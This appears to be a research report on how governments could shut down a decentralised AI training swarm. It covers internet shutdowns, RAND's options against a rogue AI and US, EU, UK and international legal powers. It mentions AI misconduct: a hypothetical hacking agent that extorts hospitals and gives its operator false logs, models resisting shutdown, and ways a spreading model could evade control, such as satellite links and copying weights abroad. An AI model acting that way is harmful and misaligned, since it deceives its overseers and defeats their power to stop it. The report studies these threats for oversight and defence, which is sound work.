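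The government could do this because one state company runs the gateway that most international traffic passes through. In January, traffic fell to almost nothing in a little over two hours. During the second shutdown, Cloudflare (2026) measured well under 1 per cent of the previous traffic. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the number of Iranian computers responding to scans from abroad fell from about 935,000 before the shutdowns to a sustained low of 10,000 to 11,000. Home connections had almost vanished. Most of the computers that still responded belonged to mobile operators' core systems, hosting companies and the state's own network, and some were reachable through other countries.

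Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that people inside Iran could still use a national network, though they complained of poor service and censorship. Senior officials had SIM cards that reached the global internet, and the government later extended these to some professions. If the national network let private customers exchange data directly, a group of Iranian nodes could have kept training together. In the first days of the January shutdown, however, the authorities had also cut domestic connections, including landlines and the officials' SIM cards. A government would need to cut domestic connections in this way to stop a swarm whose nodes were mostly inside its borders.

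Satellite dishes could bypass the gateway. Aceto and colleagues cite an estimate that activists had smuggled about 50,000 Starlink terminals into Iran since 2022, although owning one is illegal. The government began heavy jamming on 11 January. Users in some areas lost up to 80 per cent of their data packets at times, while others had little or no trouble.

A whole-copy node could work over such a link if nobody were jamming it. If the link uploads at 20 megabits a second and downloads at 150, sending a 2-gigabyte update takes about 13 minutes, and fetching the updates of 16 other nodes takes about half an hour. The node could stay in the swarm if the others accepted rounds of about 50 minutes. With 80 per cent packet loss, it would have to send each packet five times on average, so the upload alone would take more than an hour. In practice it would take much longer, because ordinary internet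 software treats lost packets as a sign of congestion and slows down.

In September 2026 Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026), which collected accounts of his remarks from X, considers them mainly an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals. Iran's difficulty is partly that SpaceX, which runs Starlink, is an American company, so the US government could order it to disconnect a terminal that Iran can only jam.

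People can also carry data by hand. During the January shutdown, many Iranians downloaded an app that passes messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth. At one megabit a second, a 2-gigabyte update would take more than four hours to make each hop, which is too slow for training. But a portable drive can hold a complete copy of a model like Covenant-72B, so somebody could still take the model across the border during a shutdown and start it again.

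Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated that the shutdown caused direct losses of $30 million to $40 million a day. The Associated Press reported that indirect losses were probably twice as large, but ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) quotes Kolahi as saying that they were about equal to the direct losses, for a total of $70 million to $80 million a day. By that estimate, 88 days cost $6.2 billion to $7 billion. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, estimates that Iranian shutdowns cost more than $37 million a day, close to Kolahi's figure for direct losses. These are rough wartime estimates, and a richer country that does more business online would lose far more.

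Connections did not return to normal immediately. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, reports that traffic was 40 per cent of its earlier level on 27 May, rose as high as 90 per cent and then settled at about 59 per cent.

An outsider could easily misjudge whether such a shutdown was working. Most of Iran's networks remained listed in the internet's global routing tables while almost no traffic reached them. After each restoration, scans appeared to find about 3.6 times as many computers as before the shutdowns. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of these apparent computers to false replies generated at Iran's gateway. If one state told another that it had disconnected a swarm's nodes, the other would need several independent kinds of measurement to check the claim.

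Short shutdowns are much more common. Sudan cut the internet ten times between 13 and 23 April 2026 to prevent cheating in exams, for about three and a half hours each time. Nodes with whole copies of the model could have kept training alone through every shutdown, but a stage-based swarm that depended on those connections would have lost about 35 hours in 11 days. Bitcoin miners in Kazakhstan also depended on the internet when it was cut in January 2022, and most of them resumed when it came back.

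### RAND's options against a rogue AI

All these measures stop at a national border. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do about an AI system that had spread around the world. He assumes that the system is outside human control, can survive without people to maintain it, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and the US government. He looks for technical responses that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. He examines a global internet shutdown, a nuclear electromagnetic pulse and specialised AI tools.

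The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers interfering with the system that directs traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting major exchange points and undersea cables.

Interfering with the routing system would require controlling most of the large backbone companies, many of them outside the United States. Disabling the directory looks more manageable because American organisations run most of its central servers, but it might hardly affect a swarm, whose nodes can store each other's numerical addresses and connect without it. Physical disconnection would be more robust, but Vermeer thinks complete disconnection is impossible on any useful timescale. There are too many exchange points, cables, private links and satellites,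 and disconnecting the main ones would slow traffic without stopping it.

Any of these measures would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of essential industries. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine, and organise that work without the internet.

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 detonations.

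It is very uncertain how much equipment these pulses would destroy. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. Vermeer sees no practical way to settle the question without setting off a pulse. Power lines are more vulnerable because long wires pick up more energy. An unplugged backup drive has no long wires attached, so it would probably be among the things most likely to survive, which makes a pulse a poor way to destroy a model's weights.

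The damage to power grids could harm people more than the AI, especially if the AI had shielded machines or backups. Other nuclear states might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. He argues that if the authorities know which data centres matter, they would do better to cut the power there.

Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI tool for use against a rogue AI. What he calls digital vermin would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A hunter/killer AI would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to break into other people's machines.

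A tightly restricted hunter may lose to an unrestricted opponent, but an unrestricted hunter could become a second rogue AI. A built-in off-switch for the vermin would help afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it. However, the hunter could use whole data centres while its opponent had to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative.

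Hacking the nodes is also directly relevant to Long's argument, because it is not physical and exact verification would not stop an intruder from deleting a node's weights or taking it offline. If most nodes ran the same software, one serious flaw could expose them all, so hacking is probably the most important alternative that Long left out.

Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the three, starting with AI tools and keeping the pulse as a last resort, but he doubts that existing technical tools would reliably defeat an AI that had already spread worldwide. He recommends planning joint responses with other countries in advance and, above all, preventing such a crisis. Vermeer presents the study as preliminary, and it covers only measures that one country could take alone, which excludes some of the more promising ones.

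It also leaves out missile or drone strikes on power stations and data centres, because Vermeer thought they would be hard to scale worldwide. They can work locally, though. In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Ohlsen reports that at the end of April Amazon still couldn't reliably serve customers from that region.

### How a commercial swarm differs

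Vermeer's main doubt about an internet shutdown is that a clever AI would find other routes. The software of an ordinary commercial swarm can't do that unless somebody builds in the ability. A node that can't reach its peers may try its saved addresses and then wait. A much less thorough shutdown could therefore stop the swarm, at least until its owners intervened.

A government can also warn, fine or pay the nodes' owners. Paying the owners of a 2,000-node swarm twice their running costs of $1.21 per node per hour to stay offline would cost about $42 million a year. By Kolahi's total, Iran's shutdown cost more than that in a single day. An open-ended offer would attract new nodes that joined only to collect the money, so it would be better to buy the existing machines once. Some owners would refuse, and if each node holds a whole copy of the model, one such owner could preserve it.

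Human owners can resist in ways that the software can't, such as buying satellite dishes, moving machines, carrying a copy abroad or challenging an order in court. A government would also find it much harder to justify widespread damage, since most commercial swarms would be far less dangerous than the one in Vermeer's scenario. For these swarms, it makes far more sense to disconnect known customers and give orders to shared services than to shut down a whole network.

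This distinction depends on the model remaining a passive product. If the model could recruit more machines, as Long feared, and find its own routes between them, the owners' cooperation would matter much less, and Vermeer's doubts would apply to the swarm too.

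## What domestic law allows a government to switch off

Even a government that knows where the nodes are needs legal authority to stop them. American officials have many relevant powers, but these depend on evidence of a crime, a threat to the grid, a war or a foreign interest in property. None applies to a model simply because it is dangerous. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity of an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

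They reach this conclusion without assuming a civilisational emergency, in which officials might soon disregard legal obstacles. Their example is a hacking agent that a mid-sized firm runs in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees, and gives the firm false logs. That case involves only one firm and one building, whereas a swarm of 640 nodes could have hundreds of owners and addresses.

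### Seizing the machines

Federal officers normally need a search warrant to enter a home or office and take a node. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a judge can issue a warrant if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a crime or equipment used to commit one. The judge can approve it by telephone within hours, and officers then have up to 14 days to carry it out. The owner can later ask the court to return the equipment.

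Training or running a large model is not in itself a crime in the United States, so officers would need evidence of another crime, such as hacking, fraud or sanctions evasion. They would also have to connect that crime to each node. If the model runs in stages on different machines, it may be hard to show which ones handled a criminal's requests. Prosecutors could argue that the whole swarm was one criminal tool, but a judge would probably want more than proof that somebody had joined the swarm, unless it existed mainly to commit crimes. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court held that officers with a warrant to search a bar and its bartender could not search the customers just for being there.

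Officers can enter without a warrant to prevent imminent serious injury. That power would cover a node directing an attack on a hospital, but it would be hard to justify using it against hundreds of machines that were only helping to train a model.

A judge can usually authorise searches only within their own federal district, one of 94. Removing all 20 replicas of a stage could therefore require warrants from a dozen courts.

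### Deleting weights remotely

Since December 2016, Rule 41 has let one judge authorise remote searches in other districts if somebody has used technology to hide where a computer is, or if investigators are looking into a hacking case that damaged computers in at least five districts.

The FBI used such warrants against PlugX, malware that hackers working for the Chinese government had installed on thousands of computers. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants from August 2024, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The FBI sent infected machines the malware's own command to delete itself, which removed it from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

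PlugX is a good precedent for the scale of such an operation but a weaker one for its target, because the owners were victims who had never agreed to run the malware. A swarm's participants install the software on purpose, so nobody has damaged their computers and the second situation doesn't apply. The first would cover participants who use a VPN to hide their location. For the rest, the government would need a warrant in each district. It would also have to persuade the judges that a rule about seizing or copying information allows officers to delete an owner's only copy of lawful data.

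The second situation would fit much better if the model had spread by breaking into computers, and one court could then authorise a nationwide clean-up. The law is therefore clearest in the scenario Long fears most, where a model recruits machines for itself, provided it does so without the owners' consent.

### Court orders to hosts and participants

Colgan and colleagues think that if companies won't act voluntarily, the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown. They place cutting the electricity last of six responses because it is the least precise and most costly. The first five are monitoring, revoking the system's credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the building and forcing network companies to disconnect it.

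A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so, without first hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. An order made this way lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same length without the other side's consent. It binds the defendants, their employees and agents, and anyone who knows about it and acts with them.

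The government still needs a legal claim, such as one under a statute that lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a continuing fraud. It also needs defendants, and could name the participants it knew and list the others as unknown, as it has done in botnet cases. If a court order reached a large cloud host, the host would probably comply within hours.

A host that had done nothing wrong might object that it was not a party to the case, but the All Writs Act of 1789 lets courts order outsiders to help carry out their decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Act that made a telephone company help the FBI record dialled numbers. The Act's limits remain disputed. In 2016 Apple refused to write software to unlock a dead gunman's phone, and the government dropped the case before an appeal could decide whether the Act required Apple to do so. Closing an account is a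 much smaller request than writing new software, so the government would have a better argument against a cloud host than it had against Apple.

### Emergency powers over electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy issue emergency orders without notice or a hearing. The emergency may be due to war, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". But the orders it describes are for temporary connections and for the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. In May 2025, for example, the Secretary used it to keep a Michigan coal plant open shortly before it was due to close.

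Using section 202(c) to switch off a node would require a contested reading of the statute. The phrase "other causes" widens the range of emergencies in which the Secretary can act, but doesn't expand the kinds of orders the Secretary can give. The Secretary could argue that the power to direct electricity to some users includes the power to direct it away from others. That argument is more convincing in a shortage, when hospitals need the power that a data centre is using, than when there is enough for both.

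Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, allows a wider range of orders but applies in fewer situations. The president must first identify a grid security emergency in writing, which can be a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm that threatens the reliability of essential parts of the grid. The Secretary may then order whatever emergency measures are necessary to protect the grid, for up to 15 days at a time. The orders can go to anyone who owns, operates or uses those essential parts.

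If a swarm's model were attacking the grid, section 215A would probably allow the Secretary to disconnect a large data centre that was taking part. It would not apply to a model helping terrorists to design a weapon, because the grid would not be in danger. The section's definition of essential infrastructure also excludes local distribution lines, so it gives no clear power over the supply to a home or small office. Local utilities answer mainly to state regulators and governors, whose emergency powers vary. Texas's Senate Bill 6, for example, allows cuts only to protect the grid.

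### Wartime powers over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) gives the president power to close communication links, but it treats radio and wires differently.

The president may close any radio station, or let the government take it over, after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. He has such powers over wired communications only if there is a war or the threat of one. The wire powers end at most six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end them sooner.

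A president could therefore close mobile masts and satellite terminals more easily than the fibre and cable connections that most nodes would use. A very literal reading of the law might count a home Wi-Fi router as a radio station, but a court might well reject that reading because Congress wrote the law long before such devices existed. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal authorities for forced network disconnection as ill-suited, untested or both. They also point out that an order must reach every company that offers a network path, because the system can use any path that remains.

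The government must pay fair compensation for what it takes over. An owner who thinks the offer is too low receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for the rest.

### Foreign property and exports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law at issue in the Tornado Cash ruling, lets the Treasury freeze foreign-owned chips in American data centres once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury can do this the same day, without a hearing. The owner keeps legal title but can't use or sell the chips. The government can confiscate them only if the United States is fighting a war or has been attacked.

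The act also exempts information that people send across borders, including publications and films. In 2020 two federal courts relied largely on this exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. Somebody who publishes model weights could make the same argument. The argument would be weaker for somebody who runs a node and sells its computing power, because that is a service.

Export controls can restrict a model even faster if one company runs it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement, in events that the University of Surrey describes as unprecedented. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces a debate from that month in which the MP Chi Onwurah referred to the American decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic can close customer accounts,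 but in a swarm without an operator, each American node would have to identify and refuse foreign users by itself.

### What the constitution limits

A president who found these laws too narrow could not legally ignore them. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress or the constitution. The same requirement would apply to emergency seizures of chips.

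Due process normally requires the government to give owners a hearing before it takes their property, but it can hold the hearing afterwards if the danger is urgent. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize 47 barrels of poultry that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue later. That reasoning would support a fast shutdown if officials had good evidence. Destroying weights would be harder to defend, because a court couldn't give them back.

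**Compensation.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. It generally owes nothing for equipment that officers hold as evidence, and in 1952 the Supreme Court refused compensation to oil companies whose depots the army had destroyed to keep the Japanese from using them. A government that shut down lawful nodes as a precaution would have a weaker case for refusing to pay. The hardware in Rahman's 625-node network, a rough guide to the cost, is worth about $441 million. That is much less than the damage from a regional blackout, so compensation alone would not rule out a seizure.

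An appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban addressed what the program did, not what it expressed. No appeals court has settled whether model weights are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of a case against Character.AI.

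These cases suggest that the government could seize a node because it was taking part in hacking, but would have more trouble banning the publication of weights. Cutting off a home's internet connection raises a separate problem, since it stops the online speech of everyone who lives there.

### Who is the provider of a swarm's model?

Laws written for AI avoid some of these difficulties because they apply to a company that can be held responsible. But Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention".

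The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can ask for documents, evaluate a model, and require its provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

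The act defines a provider as a person, company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Several parties in a swarm could meet this definition.

- **The coordinator.** The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that when a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually its coordinator. For Pluralis-8B that would clearly be Pluralis, if it placed the model on the EU market.
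- **The group as a whole.** The guidelines also allow the consortium itself to be the provider. A swarm whose members vote on changes and share its income might qualify, but the Commission would have to find somebody to receive its decision and pay the fine.
- **A company that sells access.** A website that offered the model under its own brand would be easy to identify. It may have had no part in developing the model, though, and closing it would leave the nodes running.
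- **Each participant.** Somebody who contributes one graphics card does not develop the model alone or sell it under their own name, so this reading is the least convincing.

The Commission could therefore act against today's swarms but might find no provider if a swarm has no coordinator. Even with a provider, its power applies to the European market, so it serves to restrict a model's use rather than to stop its training. The power does not include seizing chips or disconnecting nodes, and the act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

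The act's strictest duties apply above 10^25 FLOP, about 20 times what Covenant-72B used. Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers to report their own computing power and have no independent way to check it. A fully decentralised swarm may have nobody responsible for adding up the total.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave a wider gap. Their main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. If each node cost $1.21 an hour to run, a swarm that only broke even would need around 47,000 nodes to reach the revenue threshold. A court would also have to treat all the nodes' income as belonging to one developer.

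Even if they did apply, neither law would help much, because they require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but give the state no power to order a shutdown. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Courts have sometimes allowed lawsuits against networks whose founders hoped there would be no one to sue. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO, a trading platform whose token holders made decisions by voting. It delivered the court papers through the website's help chat and an online forum. In June 2023 a federal judge held that the group could be sued as an association, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website offline. The ruling supports treating a swarm's voters as one body, but nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO, so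 the reasoning was not seriously contested. A similar order would stop a swarm only if enough participants obeyed it.

### Proposed shutdown powers in the United States

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would give the government an explicit power over dangerous models and require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down.

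The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The trigger would be an incident such as a model resisting a shutdown, pursuing goals its developer did not intend, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million of damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to respond, and the company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day.

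The company would have to preserve the weights. The bill is therefore a way to stop a model from being used, without destroying it.

It would probably not cover a swarm. It applies to an entity that operates a model, offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The model must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and runs at about 40 per cent of its peak speed, $100 million buys roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 120 times what Covenant-72B used. The Secretary could change the definitions each year, so a later rule might include swarms. But anyone who ran a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes would remain exempt, which could protect volunteers.

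*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the shutdown power as a response to AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the switch would cause such harm rather than prevent it. Attackers could try to misuse a mandatory off-switch, and a mistaken order could interrupt services that hospitals or utilities depend on. The bill partly addresses these risks by requiring the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps such as slowing a model down or switching users to an earlier version.

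Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system, when the harder question is how to stop it. The objection is stronger for a swarm, because even a clear order needs somebody who can carry it out.

### The British debate over data centres

In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with ControlAI to propose a shutdown power aimed at data centres instead of AI companies. His text, the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let ministers make rules allowing them to order a data centre, or an AI system in one, to shut down. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the proposal, which was backed by 11 MPs from several parties or sitting as independents.

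A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If a data centre broke the rules, officials could close the premises or switch off its systems themselves. The owner could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

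The amendment dealt with implementation better than the American bill does. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure channels for receiving orders and hold regular exercises. However, the amendment would not cover a swarm of home machines, because they are not data centres. It would also apply only to emergencies involving a system already available to many people in Britain or to essential services, which would normally exclude a model still in training.

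The House of Commons debated the amendment on 16 June 2026 but did not add it to the bill. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling it a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it damaged essential infrastructure.

The UK government opposed a proposed AI "kill switch" in September. The Cabinet Office told the Press Association that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). Its main argument, as summarised by Slashdot, was that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks a switch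 in one country is unworkable unless AI providers and the operators of the wider infrastructure cooperate, according to Monitor (*Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, 2026).

This is a strong argument against relying on the power to stop a global swarm, because the foreign nodes would keep running. It is a weaker argument against having the power at all, because shutting down a British data centre could still end an attack that came mainly from there, or remove enough nodes to slow a training run.

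The government has rejected a power written for closing data centres and chosen narrower measures. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to help it understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The bill would also let ministers give directions to regulated companies for national security reasons. Parliament would receive copies by default, according to a government letter quoted in TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Using such a direction to close a data centre would probably be contested because the government has rejected a specific power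 to do so.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives British ministers a stronger option for extreme cases. They can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious harm to people or national security and existing law is not enough. The regulations can authorise the confiscation or destruction of property, with or without compensation, and are not limited to data centres. They must be proportionate and lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers present them to Parliament if both Houses have not approved them by then. Ministers could therefore use the act to seize or destroy a home node in a real catastrophe, but not merely because the node was part of a worrying training run.

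### How the legal powers compare

The powers in the table are American unless marked otherwise. The speeds are estimates for a government that has already found the nodes and prepared its case.

| Option | Legal basis | Who receives the order | Likely speed | Main limit | Does it clearly apply to a swarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize a node | Search warrant under Rule 41 | Officers, who search the premises | Hours to days | Needs evidence that links the node to a crime | Yes, with that evidence |
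| Delete weights on hacked computers | Remote warrant under Rule 41 | The FBI | Days to months | Covers only computers damaged without permission | Yes, if the model spread by hacking |
| Delete weights on volunteers' computers | Remote warrant under Rule 41 | The FBI | Days to months | Deletion may go beyond seizing or copying | Contested |
| Close rented accounts | Restraining order, with the All Writs Act if needed | Participants and cloud hosts | About a day | Needs a legal claim | Yes for accused participants; less clear for hosts |
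| Cut power during a grid attack | Federal Power Act, section 215A | Grid operators and large sites | Hours | Excludes local power lines | Yes, if the model threatens the grid |
| Cut power in another emergency | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Utilities | Hours | Written to keep power flowing | Contested |
| Close mobile or satellite links | 47 U.S.C. 606(c) | Radio network operators | Hours | Needs a proclaimed emergency; harms other users | Yes for masts; contested for home routers |
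| Close wired links | 47 U.S.C. 606(d) | Network operators | Hours | Needs war or a threat of war | Contested in peacetime |
| Freeze foreign-owned chips | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Owners, and Americans who deal with them | Same day | Needs a foreign threat and a foreign interest | Yes for foreign-owned hardware |
| Withdraw a model from the EU market | EU AI Act | The provider | Weeks to months | Does not stop nodes or training | Contested if there is no coordinator |
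| Confiscate nodes in a British catastrophe | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Whoever the regulations name | Hours to days | Needs a serious emergency and Parliament's approval | Yes, if the emergency is severe enough |

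## What international law allows against nodes abroad

A government's domestic powers apply only on its own territory. If it shuts down every node there, the nodes abroad may still hold a complete model. To stop that model, the government has to persuade other states to act, or act on their territory itself.

A small company might own a node of 16 H100s in a rented office in Uruguay. The company has broken no Uruguayan law, and the Uruguayan government has never heard of the node. Another government believes the swarm's model is dangerous and wants the node switched off. What that government may lawfully do depends mostly on whether Uruguay consents.

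### With the other state's consent

If Uruguay agrees, international law is hardly an obstacle. Its police can seize the machine under Uruguayan law, or let foreign officers help. The usual formal route is mutual legal assistance, in which one justice ministry asks another to search premises or seize property. This is slow; in 2013 a review group appointed by Barack Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Many treaties also let a state refuse unless the conduct is a crime in both countries, and joining a training run is generally not a crime in either.

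About 80 countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which gives them a network of 24-hour contact points. Investigators can use these to have data preserved for at least 60 days. This keeps a suspect from deleting evidence, but it doesn't shut down any nodes.

Joint police operations are carried out quickly but take a long time to prepare. In January 2021, after about two years of work, police from eight countries took over Emotet, a network of hacked computers that criminals rented out. Criminals had rebuilt it by November. In May 2024, in Operation Endgame, police took down or disrupted more than 100 servers in ten countries within three days. Removing one stage of the 640-node swarm would take only 20 raids, which is feasible by comparison. But the raids would have to be simultaneous, because three days would give the swarm plenty of time to copy the stage elsewhere. Both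 operations also targeted malware, which is illegal almost everywhere.

### Sovereignty and non-intervention

A state may not exercise police powers on another's territory without permission. After Israeli agents abducted the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation. Foreign agents who entered the Uruguayan office and carried off the servers would break the same rule.

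The law is less settled on deleting the weights from abroad. France considers that any unauthorised intrusion by a state into French systems may breach French sovereignty. Britain does not recognise a separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, and the United States holds that remote operations on foreign computers are not always illegal. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that disabling a computer in another state can violate that state's sovereignty. It reports no consensus on deleting data from a machine that still works, as the node would after losing its weights.

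Some governments have searched computers abroad without waiting for the legal question to be settled. In 2015 the FBI used a single warrant to search more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries while investigating a child abuse website.

The rule against intervention is narrower. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not coerce another on matters each state is free to decide, such as its economic system. Disabling Uruguay's data centres until its government banned swarms would be coercion, but deleting one company's files probably wouldn't be.

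The court did not regard an American trade embargo as unlawful intervention, so economic pressure on Uruguay is less legally risky than hacking, though trade treaties may restrict it. Paying the company to switch off its machine would break none of these rules.

### Force and self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state. A missile fired at the office would plainly violate it, even if it destroyed only two servers and hurt nobody. Lawyers disagree about a small armed raid, which some consider too minor to count as force. Deleting the weights would probably not count as force, because most governments compare the effects of a cyber operation with those of a conventional weapon, though France has not ruled out treating an operation without physical effects as force.

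Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not one, however dangerous the model may become.

The best-known test for acting before an attack dates from 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. Some lawyers reject even this exception because the Charter mentions only an attack that occurs. Others want a wider exception for threats that are catastrophic but less immediate. The Security Council showed little sympathy for the wider version in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor.

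The argument for self-defence would be much stronger if the swarm's model were already killing people by attacking hospitals, and the Uruguayan node were taking part. Even then, Uruguay would not be the attacker. The United States and several allies argue, as they did in Syria from 2014, that a state may use force against a non-state attacker in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop it. The International Court of Justice has not accepted this argument, and many governments reject it. The argument would hardly apply to Uruguay unless somebody had first asked its government to act.

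The Security Council can override a host state's refusal. Under Article 41 it can call on states to interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", a phrase broad enough to cover a swarm's internet connections. Under Article 42 it can authorise force. A Council resolution is the soundest legal basis for acting against an unwilling host, but it needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States.

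### Countermeasures and necessity

A state wronged by another state may respond with an act that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty or hacking a government network. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for these countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. They must be proportionate, aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, and not involve force. A state cannot use them against the node in Uruguay, because Uruguay has done nothing wrong.

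Uruguay could be responsible for a node on its territory once it knew about it. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said more broadly that states may not knowingly let their territory be used to violate other states' rights. If the node were attacking foreign hospitals and Uruguay ignored a warning, France, Germany and Japan would probably consider Uruguay in breach of this duty. Britain and Israel are not convinced that the duty is binding online. If the node were only training a model, it would not be violating other states' rights, so Uruguay would have no duty to stop it.

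A state can plead necessity even if no one has done wrong. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, it may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it harms, and it can't use the plea if it helped to cause the danger. Even if the plea succeeds, it may still owe compensation.

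In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. No government protested. Like the node, the tanker was private property connected to a state that had done nothing wrong, but it was outside that state's territory.

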